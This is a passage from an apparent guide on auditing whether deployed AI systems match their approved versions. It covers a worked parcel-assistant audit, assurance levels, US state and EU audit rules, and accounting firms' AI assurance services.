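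The auditor therefore looks at what the two changes did. One corrected a depot's opening hours on a help page, and a manager had approved it by phone without recording the approval. The other was an update to the serving software in Portugal on 11 August. By default, the new version converted the weights to 8 bits while loading them, which the baseline forbids. The servers' start-up logs show that customers in Portugal used this quantised copy for nine days, until 20 August, when an engineer traced some odd answers to the conversion and switched it off.

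The auditor was lucky to find this, because a sample of 59 changes out of 600 had only about a 10% chance of including that update. The hashes could not have revealed the problem, because the files on disk never changed.

The re-run requests should have been more useful, but the auditor had averaged their results. The assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day, a tenth of them in Portugal, so the quantised copy handled about 9,000 of the quarter's 920,000 conversations, or 1%. Only about three of the 300 re-run requests would have come from it. At 150 tokens per answer, that is 450 tokens out of 45,000, too few to shift the average noticeably.

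The auditor next checks whether the same thing happened elsewhere. On 5 October, the auditor re-runs about 2,000 requests, in groups of 40 for each country and week. Each group has about 6,000 tokens, which should be enough to reveal an 8-bit copy if the reference copy runs on the same chips and software. A nine-day episode would always fill at least five days of some week. With about 50 groups, the auditor sets the limit for each at a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at about 5%. Only the Portuguese group for 11 to 17 August exceeds the limit, and day-by-day re-runs confirm the dates in the start-up logs.

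By then the company has deleted the conversations from 1 to 6 July. Under the IAASB's standard, being unable to carry out one procedure doesn't limit the scope of the audit if other procedures provide enough evidence. The start-up logs for those six days show no conversion, and the requests re-run at the end of July matched, so the auditor accepts this evidence in place of the deleted conversations.

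The auditor also checks every other update to the serving software, and all of them have approvals. Other help-page edits may still lack a recorded approval. The auditor reports this weakness to the company's managers, but it does not make the published statement false, because the statement is about which version customers received. The weakness would matter much more if the company had claimed that its change control was effective.

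### Whether nine days is material

The company could reasonably argue that the quantised copy did little harm. It answers 975 of the 1,000 approval questions correctly. When the auditor re-runs all 9,000 affected conversations on the reference copy, the refund decision differs in only 18. Refunds are capped at €50, so those 18 differences total at most €900.

But the auditor should conclude that the mismatch is material. It affected 1% of conversations, twice the limit in the plan, and the IAASB lists the number of people affected as a factor in judging materiality. The company had also told people that every customer got the approved version, and nobody had tested the 8-bit copy before customers used it. The low cost is worth reporting too, but raising the limit after seeing the result would be wrong.

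Intent also matters, because if a manager had ordered the conversion to save money and then hidden it, the auditor would have to reconsider everything else the company had provided, including the logs. The engineer's notes from 20 August suggest an accident.

The auditor must also judge whether the problem is pervasive, which broadly means that it isn't confined to particular parts of the statement or that it affects a substantial proportion of it. This problem affected one setting in one country for nine days, so it is material but not pervasive.

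### Reasonable and limited assurance

In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and gives a positive opinion. In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything suggested that the statement was materially wrong. The materiality limit is the same for both, because it depends on what the readers need.

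For the parcel assistant, a limited engagement might consist of interviews with the engineers, hashes from a few servers and a sample of 20 changes. That sample would have about a 3% chance of including the Portuguese update. If it did include the update, the auditor would have to investigate further, even in a limited engagement. The auditor also has to explain in the report that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable engagement.

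Reasonable assurance isn't certainty, because the auditor relies on samples and judgement. The IAASB notes that the overall level of assurance can't ordinarily be expressed as a number. The 95% confidence figure above covers only the uncertainty from checking a random sample of changes, and there is no comparable figure for the chance that someone has forged the log.

An auditor can also give separate conclusions at different levels of assurance. It might make sense to give reasonable assurance about the stored files but only limited assurance about what ran for all users, particularly if the auditor could not test the log.

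### Wording the conclusion

An unqualified conclusion (the IAASB's term is "unmodified") means that the auditor found no material error. A qualified conclusion means that the statement holds except for a specified problem, and an adverse conclusion means that the problem is both material and pervasive. The parcel company should get a qualified conclusion. The main parts of the report might read:

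| Part of the report | Model wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | We compared the assistant in all four countries with the approved baseline of 12 June 2026. |
| Period | 1 July to 30 September 2026. |
| Level | Reasonable assurance. |
| Qualified conclusion | In our opinion, except for the nine days described below, the company's statement that every customer received the approved version is correct in all material respects. |
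| Reason | From 11 to 19 August, customers in Portugal received an 8-bit copy that the baseline does not allow. It handled about 9,000 conversations, 1% of the total. |
| Evidence | We relied on the company's request log, which contained all 300 of our test requests. |
| Exclusions | We did not assess whether the approved version is safe, accurate or lawful, or whether the help pages are correct. |
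| Expiry | This report does not describe the assistant after 31 December 2026, or after any earlier change to the weights, numerical format, filters or refund limit. |

The expiry date is necessary because the IAASB does not require the auditor to do any more work after the date of the report.

With different findings, the conclusion might read:

| Conclusion | Findings | Model wording |
|---|---|---|
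| Unqualified, reasonable assurance | No material mismatch | In our opinion, the company's statement is correct in all material respects. |
| Unqualified, limited assurance | No sign of a material mismatch after less work | In the limited work described below, we found no reason to believe that the company's statement is materially wrong. |
| Adverse | The 8-bit copy ran in all four countries for 60 days | The company's statement is not correct, because an unapproved copy served all customers for 60 of the 92 days. |
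| Disclaimer | The company has lost the request log for July and August | We could not obtain enough evidence to reach a conclusion, and we do not express one. |

The company might then rewrite its statement to admit the nine days. The new statement would be accurate, but the IAASB generally still calls for a qualified or adverse conclusion about the system itself. If the contract requires a conclusion on the company's statement instead, that conclusion can be unqualified, but the auditor must draw attention to the admitted mismatch. A shop that read only the word "unqualified" could miss it.

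### "Matches the approved version" does not mean "safe"

A system that matches its baseline can still have dangers that the approval tests missed, but readers could easily mistake an unqualified conclusion for a safety certificate. The auditor should therefore state the exclusions in plain words, close to the conclusion.

In the opinion piece *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) warns that customers might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement if major risks fall outside an assessment's scope. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but her warning applies to her own industry's reports. A badge on a website makes this mistake more likely. The IAASB allows auditors to use a symbol only if a written report is readily available with it, for example through a link.

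A reader could also apply the conclusion to the wrong product. An audit may correctly find that a company's best-known system is well controlled while a riskier one goes unexamined, a problem Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness." If the parcel company had a second assistant for its drivers, the report would provide no evidence about it.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI developers. The auditor trusts the company less at each higher level, whereas the terms "reasonable assurance" and "limited assurance" don't specify how much the auditor trusts the company.

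| Level | Typical length and cost | Assumption about honesty | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | The company's statements are largely true | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | The company isn't actively deceiving the auditor, and the samples are representative | Sophisticated fraud; hidden systems |
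| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company may cut corners or conceal things, but the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company may be trying hard to cheat, with ample resources | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

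They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, not yet feasible for three reasons. The auditor would need to know that nothing important was missing, but someone could switch off a safety feature in moments or carry the weights out on a USB stick. The auditor would also have to keep monitoring, because even a complete picture can go out of date almost immediately. And the information that would convince an outsider is often what the company most needs to protect. They thought that, with enough investment, AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027.

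There has been some movement towards AAL-3 since then. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI in September 2026, the chief executives of frontier AI companies have committed to hosting outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. GovAI recommends that these assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. Critics interviewed by Krywko worry that assessors who work alongside a company's staff will become too friendly with them to criticise the company. Employee-like access also doesn't fully solve the problem of missing information, since employees may not know about every system.

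AAL-2 is the first level at which the audit covers whether the deployed version matches the approved one. Auditors at that level check that the model they examined is the one in use. The parcel audit assumes about as much honesty from the company as AAL-2 does. Its 300 test requests guard against random gaps in the log, but not against a company that recognises the auditor's accounts and logs only those requests correctly.

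To rule out that kind of deception, the auditor would need methods that Brundage and colleagues reserve for AAL-4, such as hardware attestation and tamper-evident logs. But the auditor may be able to get strong evidence of a version match well before AAL-4 is feasible for a whole company. A secret training run could overturn a conclusion about the company's overall risk, but it wouldn't change which version customers were using. If only machines running the approved version can decrypt customers' requests, the auditor doesn't have to find every other system the company owns.

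## What laws and commitments now ask outside auditors to check

The parcel company hired its auditor by choice, but the EU will require outside checks for certain high-risk systems from December 2027, and Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest AI developers from January 2028. Other schemes are voluntary, or regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. None of the published texts expressly requires an auditor to confirm that the version in use is the one that was assessed.

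| Measure | Who is checked | By whom, and how often | Access | Must anyone match the versions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Large frontier developers | Independent third party, yearly | All materials reasonably necessary | Only if the developer's own rules require it |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody has to be | Designated or registered auditors, when hired | Whatever the company grants | No |
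| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody | The law only orders a study | None | No |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Outside auditor or evaluator; no reported schedule | No reported terms | No |
| US testing under the June 2026 order | Developers that volunteer | Federal government, before release | Confidential | Confidential |
| EU AI Act, Annex VII | Providers of some high-risk systems | Notified body, before sale and periodically afterwards | Documents, data and premises; the model itself as a last resort | Partly, through a duty to report changes |

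### The Illinois audit clause

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to the law firm Cooley. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including operations used in later fine-tuning. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, need an audit. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The parcel company would be exempt because it didn't train its model.

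The auditor checks "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10 of the Act. Section 10 requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The duty to report serious incidents is in Section 15, so on a literal reading the auditor doesn't have to check it. However, Cooley and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describe the audit as covering the whole Act.

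Section 10 does not require the auditor to compare the deployed model with the assessed one, though parts of it could lead the auditor to do so. Before deploying a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one, a large developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments. To check whether the developer published every required report, an auditor has to find out which versions it deployed and when. However, the developer's own framework describes how it decides that a modification is substantial. The EU rule on substantial modification has the same weakness, because the provider largely decides which changes it has foreseen.

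The transparency report must include the release date, languages and intended uses, but it doesn't have to include a hash or version number. The summaries must be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims", but without a hash, an outsider still can't tell which weights they describe.

The framework itself is a more promising basis for checks, because the developer has to comply with whatever it has written there. If the developer promises in the framework to compare the weights on its servers with the assessed weights every day, the auditor has to check that it did. If the framework lists a filter as protection against misuse and some servers run without it, the developer has broken its framework even if the weights are right. If the framework doesn't mention versions, the auditor has little to test.

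The Act also forbids a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A false claim that users were getting the assessed model might fall under this rule.

Many of the mismatches described earlier would probably fall outside the audit. The sycophantic GPT-4o update and the Claude Code faults annoyed or misled many people but had no obvious connection with catastrophic risk. An unapproved 8-bit copy would matter under the Act only if it weakened a protection in the framework or counted as a substantial modification.

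### What the Illinois auditor can see and must report

The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. Logs and stored files seem to fit this wording, but tests on a live server may not, so an auditor would be wise to settle that question in the contract.

The developer may require the auditor to read the materials on site, and may restrict copying, note-taking and removal. Those limits are understandable when the materials include weights worth stealing, but they could prevent the auditor from keeping a baseline for the following year. A hash reveals almost nothing about the weights, so the auditor should at least ask to take the hashes away.

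The audit must be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase comes from financial auditing, where it refers to an established body of rules. Frontier AI has no equivalent yet, so two competent auditors could reasonably disagree about whether checking the running version is part of the job. The auditor must also have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company being audited may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

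The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the auditor's method and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. Readers could then see whether the auditor examined production servers or only policy documents, unless the developer redacted that information.

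A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework risks a civil penalty, which only the state's Attorney General can seek in court. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share.

### California regulates the auditors

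California passed two laws about AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires companies to be audited. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly rules out such a requirement, and a California State Senate press release describes the framework as voluntary. California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors the state designates as having shown expertise in assessing AI risks. It must also develop procedures for suspending them, for example over conflicts of interest or poor record-keeping.

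A designated auditor may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but not payment that depends on the result. Each year it reports its standards and methods to the agency and the legislature. Hiring an auditor does not make a company immune from lawsuits, since a court may treat an audit under the state's standards as relevant evidence but not as conclusive.

Under SB 813, the agency must consider an auditor's abilities "with respect to an AI system or model in operation". Applicants have to submit their methods anyway, so the agency could read this wording as a reason to ask how they establish which version is in operation, but the law doesn't oblige it to.

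The second law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. Such an audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An applicant supplies its certifications, a description of up to 500 words and a standard operating procedure, parts of which it may redact to protect trade secrets. The law doesn't require the agency to test an applicant's competence before registering it, and the register must include a statement that California doesn't endorse the listed auditors.

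The rules on how registered auditors work are stricter. An auditor may not evaluate a system or control that it designed or operated for the client. People who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit while working for the client must wait 12 months before joining the audit team. The auditor keeps the evidence behind its results for at least ten years, which would help if someone later disputed which version had been running.

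The report also has to describe the audit's limitations, including any material gaps in the evidence, systems or access available. In a configuration audit, if the live service was within the scope but the company showed the auditor only stored files, the report would have to disclose that. Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on reporting and independence by following their own profession's standards, as long as the report covers the required subject matter.

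Cooley notes that California's existing law on frontier developers doesn't require independent audits, and New York's doesn't either. The register will therefore govern how audits are done but won't create much demand for them, at least among frontier developers.

### Virginia ordered a study

Virginia's HB 797, published in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026), only directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study whether Virginia should have a framework for independent verification organisations and report by 1 November 2026. The commission must consider risks, possible measures of risk, existing standards, other states' practices and cost. If it favours a framework, it must also consider licensing the organisations.

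Virginia's legislature provided $25,000 to evaluate a framework for independent verification organizations, according to the General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for third-party audit laws, expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). HB 797 doesn't mention comparing versions, and it puts no duty on developers or auditors.

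### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment.
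2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

Suppose one of these companies adopted a daily hash check on its servers as an internal control. The internal team would confirm whether the check ran on every server, the outside auditor might introduce a wrong file to see whether it triggered the alarm, and the board committee would hear about any unresolved mismatch. This would verify versions well, but the accord leaves the choice of controls largely to the company, so an auditor could truthfully report that every control was working at a company that had no control on versions.

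The accord doesn't define a qualified auditor. Neither Mascellino nor Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says how often audits should take place, what the auditor may see or whether anyone will publish the results. The accord is only a page long and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

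Amazon isn't among the signatories, although its Bedrock platform serves Claude. The 2025 misrouting affected Bedrock and Google's platform at very different rates, so an audit of only the developer's own servers could miss a mismatch on another company's.

### Federal testing before release

The US government also tests some models before the public gets them. In May 2026 the Department of Commerce announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block their release.

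An executive order followed on 2 June. In August, the White House met the leading companies to go over a voluntary framework under which the government can review frontier models (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Forlini reported on the day of the meeting that the White House had no plans to publish the framework (2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). On 9 September, a coalition asked the president to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*).

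Because the framework is confidential, the public can't tell whether anything links the tested model to the released one. A developer may keep training a model after handing it over, quantise it for release, or change its filters in response to the test results. Some of these changes would make the model safer, but the government's results would still describe an earlier version. The Llama 4 Maverick case showed how easily people can credit a released model with a different version's score.

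The government could link the system it tested to the one released fairly easily. Its testers could record a hash of the weights and a copy of the configuration on the day of the test, and the developer could sign a statement on release day listing any differences. Someone with access to the servers would still have to confirm that the statement was true, and no one is assigned to do that after release under a pre-release testing arrangement.

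The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and require developers of advanced systems to take part. A compulsory test would still not show that the released version was the one tested unless the rules also tied the result to that version.

Federal action could also affect the Illinois audit requirement. A developer can comply with parts of the Illinois Act by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent. To be designated, the federal document must, among other conditions, require independent audits. A voluntary accord presumably wouldn't qualify. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers, so the audit requirement could be challenged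 before the first audit is due.

### Notified bodies in the EU

The EU's conformity assessment is closer to an ordinary approval because it concerns a particular system. Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems will carry it out themselves. The main exception is biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have applied official standards or specifications that cover the requirements. Otherwise they must use a notified body, which is an organisation, often a private testing company, that a national authority has designated to assess products. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing assessment.

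Under Annex VII of the AI Act, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system, which must include procedures for managing modifications, and the AI system's technical documentation. It gets full access to the training, validation and test data, and it can ask for further tests or run its own. It can see the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary and all other reasonable ways of verifying conformity have proved insufficient. This would restrict an auditor who wanted to hash the weights routinely, unless the provider agreed to it.

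If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which lasts at most four years for a stand-alone system. During that time, the provider must tell the notified body before making any change that could affect compliance or the system's intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

The notified body also carries out periodic audits to make sure that the provider maintains and applies its quality management system. Annex VII doesn't set the interval. During these audits the notified body may, but doesn't have to, test the certified systems again, so it could compare a running system with the certified one. Its right of entry covers the places where the provider designs, develops and tests the system. If an airport runs a face recognition system on its own servers, a notified body could audit the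 provider's offices every year without seeing the copy that scans passengers.

These requirements also start on the postponed dates, December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Whether the provider of an older system needs an assessment may therefore depend on a record of which version was running on the starting date.

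Cooley reports that Vietnam's AI law also requires high-risk systems to undergo conformity assessment, audits and independent testing before deployment and again after significant changes.

### How close this comes to a duty to verify the version

Annex VII of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring outside auditors to check that the deployed system is the approved one. A system with an undeclared change that affects compliance no longer matches its certificate, and an auditor who samples the change records properly has a fair chance of finding the change. But the provider must report the change, and the notified body can finish its periodic audit without looking at a running system. Most high-risk systems won't have a notified body.

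In Illinois, a developer could impose the duty on itself by promising in its framework to serve only assessed versions and to keep the evidence. The yearly audit and the penalties would then apply to that promise without new legislation. But the more a developer promises, the more an auditor can find fault with, so the Act creates some incentive to write vague frameworks.

California might be able to counteract this if its criteria for designated auditors included a way to identify which version is running, and if developers hired the same auditors for their Illinois audits. Version checks could then become part of accepted practice. Because Illinois auditors have to follow best practices, a developer would find it harder to argue that the check was optional.

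## How a financial audit firm would carry out the work

Financial audit firms already check computer systems, because most of the figures in a company's accounts come from software. An auditor can't recalculate a million invoices, so they recalculate a few, then check who could change the invoicing program during the year and whether each change had approval. If the program stayed the same, a calculation that was right in March was also right in October.

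US rules for auditing listed companies let an auditor who has tested an automated calculation use that test as a benchmark. In later years, the auditor may skip the test after confirming that the program hasn't changed and that the controls over changes, access and operations still work. This is very close to a configuration audit, but it works less well for AI because an unchanged model, unlike an unchanged invoicing program, may give different answers to the same input.

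AI has begun to matter in ordinary financial audits too. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, now advises auditors to find out early how far a company relies on AI in its financial reporting, even indirectly (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). If 3% of the parcel assistant's 10,000 daily conversations end in a refund of up to €50, refunds could reach about €5.5 million a year, so the company's financial auditor may already have a reason to ask which version was running.

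### SOC 2 reports

Audit firms also examine companies that provide services to others. A cloud company's customers can't all send in their own auditors, so one firm examines the company's controls and writes a report for all of them. For technology companies this is usually a System and Organization Controls 2 (SOC 2) report, which can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked throughout a period, often six or twelve months.

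Suppose the parcel company compares the weights on every server with the baseline each night. For a Type 1 report dated 30 June, the firm would confirm that the check exists and could detect a wrong file. For a Type 2 report covering January to June, it would also examine whether the check ran and whether anyone dealt with the alarms. If the firm sampled 25 of the 181 nights at random, it would have about a 47% chance of missing a five-night lapse. But each result is only a line in a log, so the firm could read all 181 instead.

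A clean Type 2 report doesn't establish which model users got, because the firm's opinion is about the company's controls. The nightly check could work as designed while the serving software converted the weights to 8 bits after the files passed the check. A company with hardly any controls might also, by luck, have served the right model throughout.

A company that rents its model through an API can exclude the supplier's controls from its own SOC 2 report if it discloses the exclusion, so the report may not cover the model at all. The auditor then looks at how the company monitors the supplier. For companies that use other firms' AI, the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to interview staff about how they respond to model updates and other changes by suppliers, but an interview won't reveal a change that the staff never heard about.

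### Testing a claim about the running system

To reach a conclusion about the model itself, the firm needs a separate assurance engagement. Suppose the parcel company claims that the system in production from January to June was the approved version. Outside the US, the firm would probably assess that claim under ISAE 3000, the international standard used for the model opinion above. In the US, it would use the AICPA's attestation standards (unrelated to hardware attestation), under which an "examination" gives reasonable assurance and a "review" gives limited assurance. The AICPA proposed revisions to these standards in February and March 2026. Its standards board discussed the comments in August but had not yet approved a final version, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*.

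Before accepting the work, the firm has to confirm that it is independent and competent and that it can get the evidence. Access to the evidence may be the hardest requirement to meet. The Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* points out that AI developers rarely let outsiders check their proprietary software. Financial auditors do much of their work after the year has ended, but the parcel assistant deletes conversations after 90 days. A firm hired in July could not re-run any conversations from before early April, and would have to rely on other records for half the period.

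The company's managers make the claim, and they need their own grounds for it. Many companies would struggle with this. Alkan reports a Grant Thornton survey of nearly 1,000 senior US business leaders, in which 78% lacked full confidence that their organisation could pass an independent audit of its AI governance within 90 days. (Grant Thornton sells advice on the subject.)

The parcel company's claim is also too vague to test. It doesn't identify the approved version, and it is unclear whether "the system in production" includes the backup model. A better version would be "From 1 January to 30 June 2027, every customer conversation ran on the configuration in the baseline of 12 June 2026, with no changes except those the baseline allows."

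The firm then needs suitable criteria, which are benchmarks clear and complete enough for another competent auditor to reach a similar conclusion. The baseline would qualify if it contained hashes, the numerical format and a tolerance, but "the answers did not get noticeably worse" would be too vague. An accountant can check whether the baseline includes a tolerance, but an engineer must judge whether it is so loose that an 8-bit copy would pass. The report's readers also need access to the criteria. If the company wants to keep its system prompt secret, the firm can restrict the report to named readers who have seen the baseline.

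*Cybersecurity Attestation* lists four ways auditors test a control: inquiry, observation, inspection and reperformance. For the parcel company's release procedure, the firm could ask an engineer who approves new versions, watch a release, read the change records, and try to release an unapproved file on a test server to see whether the software blocks it. The attempted release is the most convincing of these tests. The firm also needs direct evidence of which AI system ran. The table shows how accountants and outside engineers might divide that work.

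| Evidence | Accountants | Outside engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Confirm its date and that nobody has altered it since | Judge whether it covers everything that affects the answers |
| Changes | Match each request with its test report, approval and release | Read what the change does, including any new default settings |
| Servers | Compare the company's list with the cloud provider's invoices | Compute the hashes on a separate computer and find out which machines receive requests |
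| Request log | Match every refund paid with a logged conversation | Check that the logged text is what the model received |
| Re-runs | Choose a sample from every country and month | Run the reference copy and interpret the differences |

Accountants are well suited to much of this work. Matching refunds with logged conversations is ordinary accounting, and it could reveal missing conversations without requiring anyone to understand the model.

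### Relying on a specialist

Both ISAE 3000 and the US standards allow the firm to use a specialist from another field. The firm has to assess the specialist's competence and objectivity, agree on the work, and evaluate the results. An engineer who had helped the parcel company set up its servers would not be objective. PwC's AI assurance teams combine machine learning knowledge with experience in audit and internal controls. Specialists may also have to meet the independence rules. The Journal of Accountancy reports that a revised AICPA definition of the engagement team takes effect on 15 December, so a firm hiring outside engineers should check whether it covers them.

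The partner who signs the report has to question the specialist's results. In the parcel audit above, an accountant would have noticed that the Portuguese update lacked an approval, but probably not that it switched the weights to 8 bits. The first re-runs were technically correct but also missed the switch. A partner should be able to ask how large a problem the test could have missed, but doesn't have to know how to operate the reference copy.

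For a higher-risk engagement, a reviewer from outside the team goes over the main judgements before the firm issues the report. In this work, those judgements would include the materiality limit, the tolerance, and any decision to accept logs in place of deleted conversations. The reviewer might well need a second engineer to challenge the tolerance.

The company's managers sign a letter confirming that they have given the audit firm all the relevant information. The firm signs the conclusion and takes full responsibility for it, even if specialist engineers did most of the testing. The report may mention these specialists, but not in a way that suggests the firm is less responsible.

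A firm without enough expertise for this could do a smaller job called agreed-upon procedures. The client and the firm agree on exact steps, such as hashing the files on all 24 servers on three dates, and the firm reports the results without giving a conclusion. A regulator with its own engineers might prefer this, because it could interpret the results itself.

### What accountants now offer for AI

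In October 2026, the AICPA announced a joint certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents. The partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) reports that it combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1. It is still in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

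AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls, with an annual audit and quarterly technical retests, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, says that outside auditors accredited for AIUC-1 assess the controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate.

One of AIUC's examples is an agent that tries to make an unauthorised refund. The auditor looks at the agent's permissions, transaction limits and action records, and the agent is tested separately to see whether it can be made to exceed its authority. These checks would probably reveal that someone had raised the parcel assistant's refund limit to €500, if the higher limit was still in place on the day of the check. A one-day retest each quarter would miss a nine-day change about nine times out of ten.

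The retests also measure behaviour, which is weak evidence that the deployed system is the approved one. KPMG's document tool aIQ Capture went through more than 900 tests for problems such as hallucinations and prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text an agent reads). CFO Dive reports that the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities. A different model in the same product might do equally well. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered, and to ask for the results of the latest retest.

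Accounting firms also certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Certification covers the company's policies and procedures, so a certified company could have many AI systems that no certifier has tested. The US accreditation body ANAB accredited its first certifier for the standard in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that was accredited in May 2025. Aprio, another accounting firm, was accredited in 2026 (O'Bannon, 2026, *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*). A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for certifiers, including what their auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit should take.

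Germany's institute of public auditors has a standard for auditing particular AI systems, IDW PS 861. The auditor tests the company's written description of its system, either on one date or over a period, much as in the two types of SOC 2 report. This suits the parcel company's claim fairly well because the description could include the hashes and numerical format. Alkan reports that around 60% of German audit firms now have an AI competence centre.

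The Big Four accounting firms have their own AI assurance services. PwC's *Building trust in your AI systems* offers an "AI Risk Report" under AICPA standards, and KPMG's *What does it mean to “assure AI” in finance?* (2026) argues that auditors must examine data, models and controls as well as the resulting figures. EY's *Building trust through assurance in an AI-driven world* lists algorithmic audits and checks on AI suppliers among the services the firm expects to grow. All three firms write about AI systems operating or performing as intended, but none describes comparing the running weights with the approved ones.

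### Whether the criteria cover the running model

A firm can test only what its criteria cover, and most of the published criteria deal with how a company manages changes.

| Criteria | What the auditor examines | Closest requirement | Must anyone compare the running model with the approved one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, current | Controls over a service | Test and approve changes; prevent or detect unauthorised software | No |
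| SOC 2, proposed | The same, with more on AI | Points on AI governance and model monitoring | Not among the changes Umesh reports |
| AIUC-1 | One AI agent | Approve changes, test before release, keep logs | Not among the controls in AIUC's submission |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's management of AI | Control planned changes | No |
| IDW PS 861 | One AI system | The company's description of the system | It can be included in the description |
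| OWASP's AI security standard | An AI system's security | Verify signed model files at approval and on loading | Partly |

The current SOC 2 criteria come closer than the table suggests. They include "points of focus", which are examples of what a good control might involve. One example is software that raises an alarm when someone alters an important file, so a firm could test a nightly hash check in a SOC 2 examination. But a company doesn't have to meet every point of focus, so one without such a check could still get a clean report.

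The proposed revision would add points of focus on topics such as data poisoning, prompt manipulation and training data management. The AICPA is accepting comments until 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027. In November it also proposed changes to the rules for how a company describes its system in a SOC 2 report (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). Those rules would be a good place to require the model's version and a hash of its weights, so that customers could see which model the auditor had examined.

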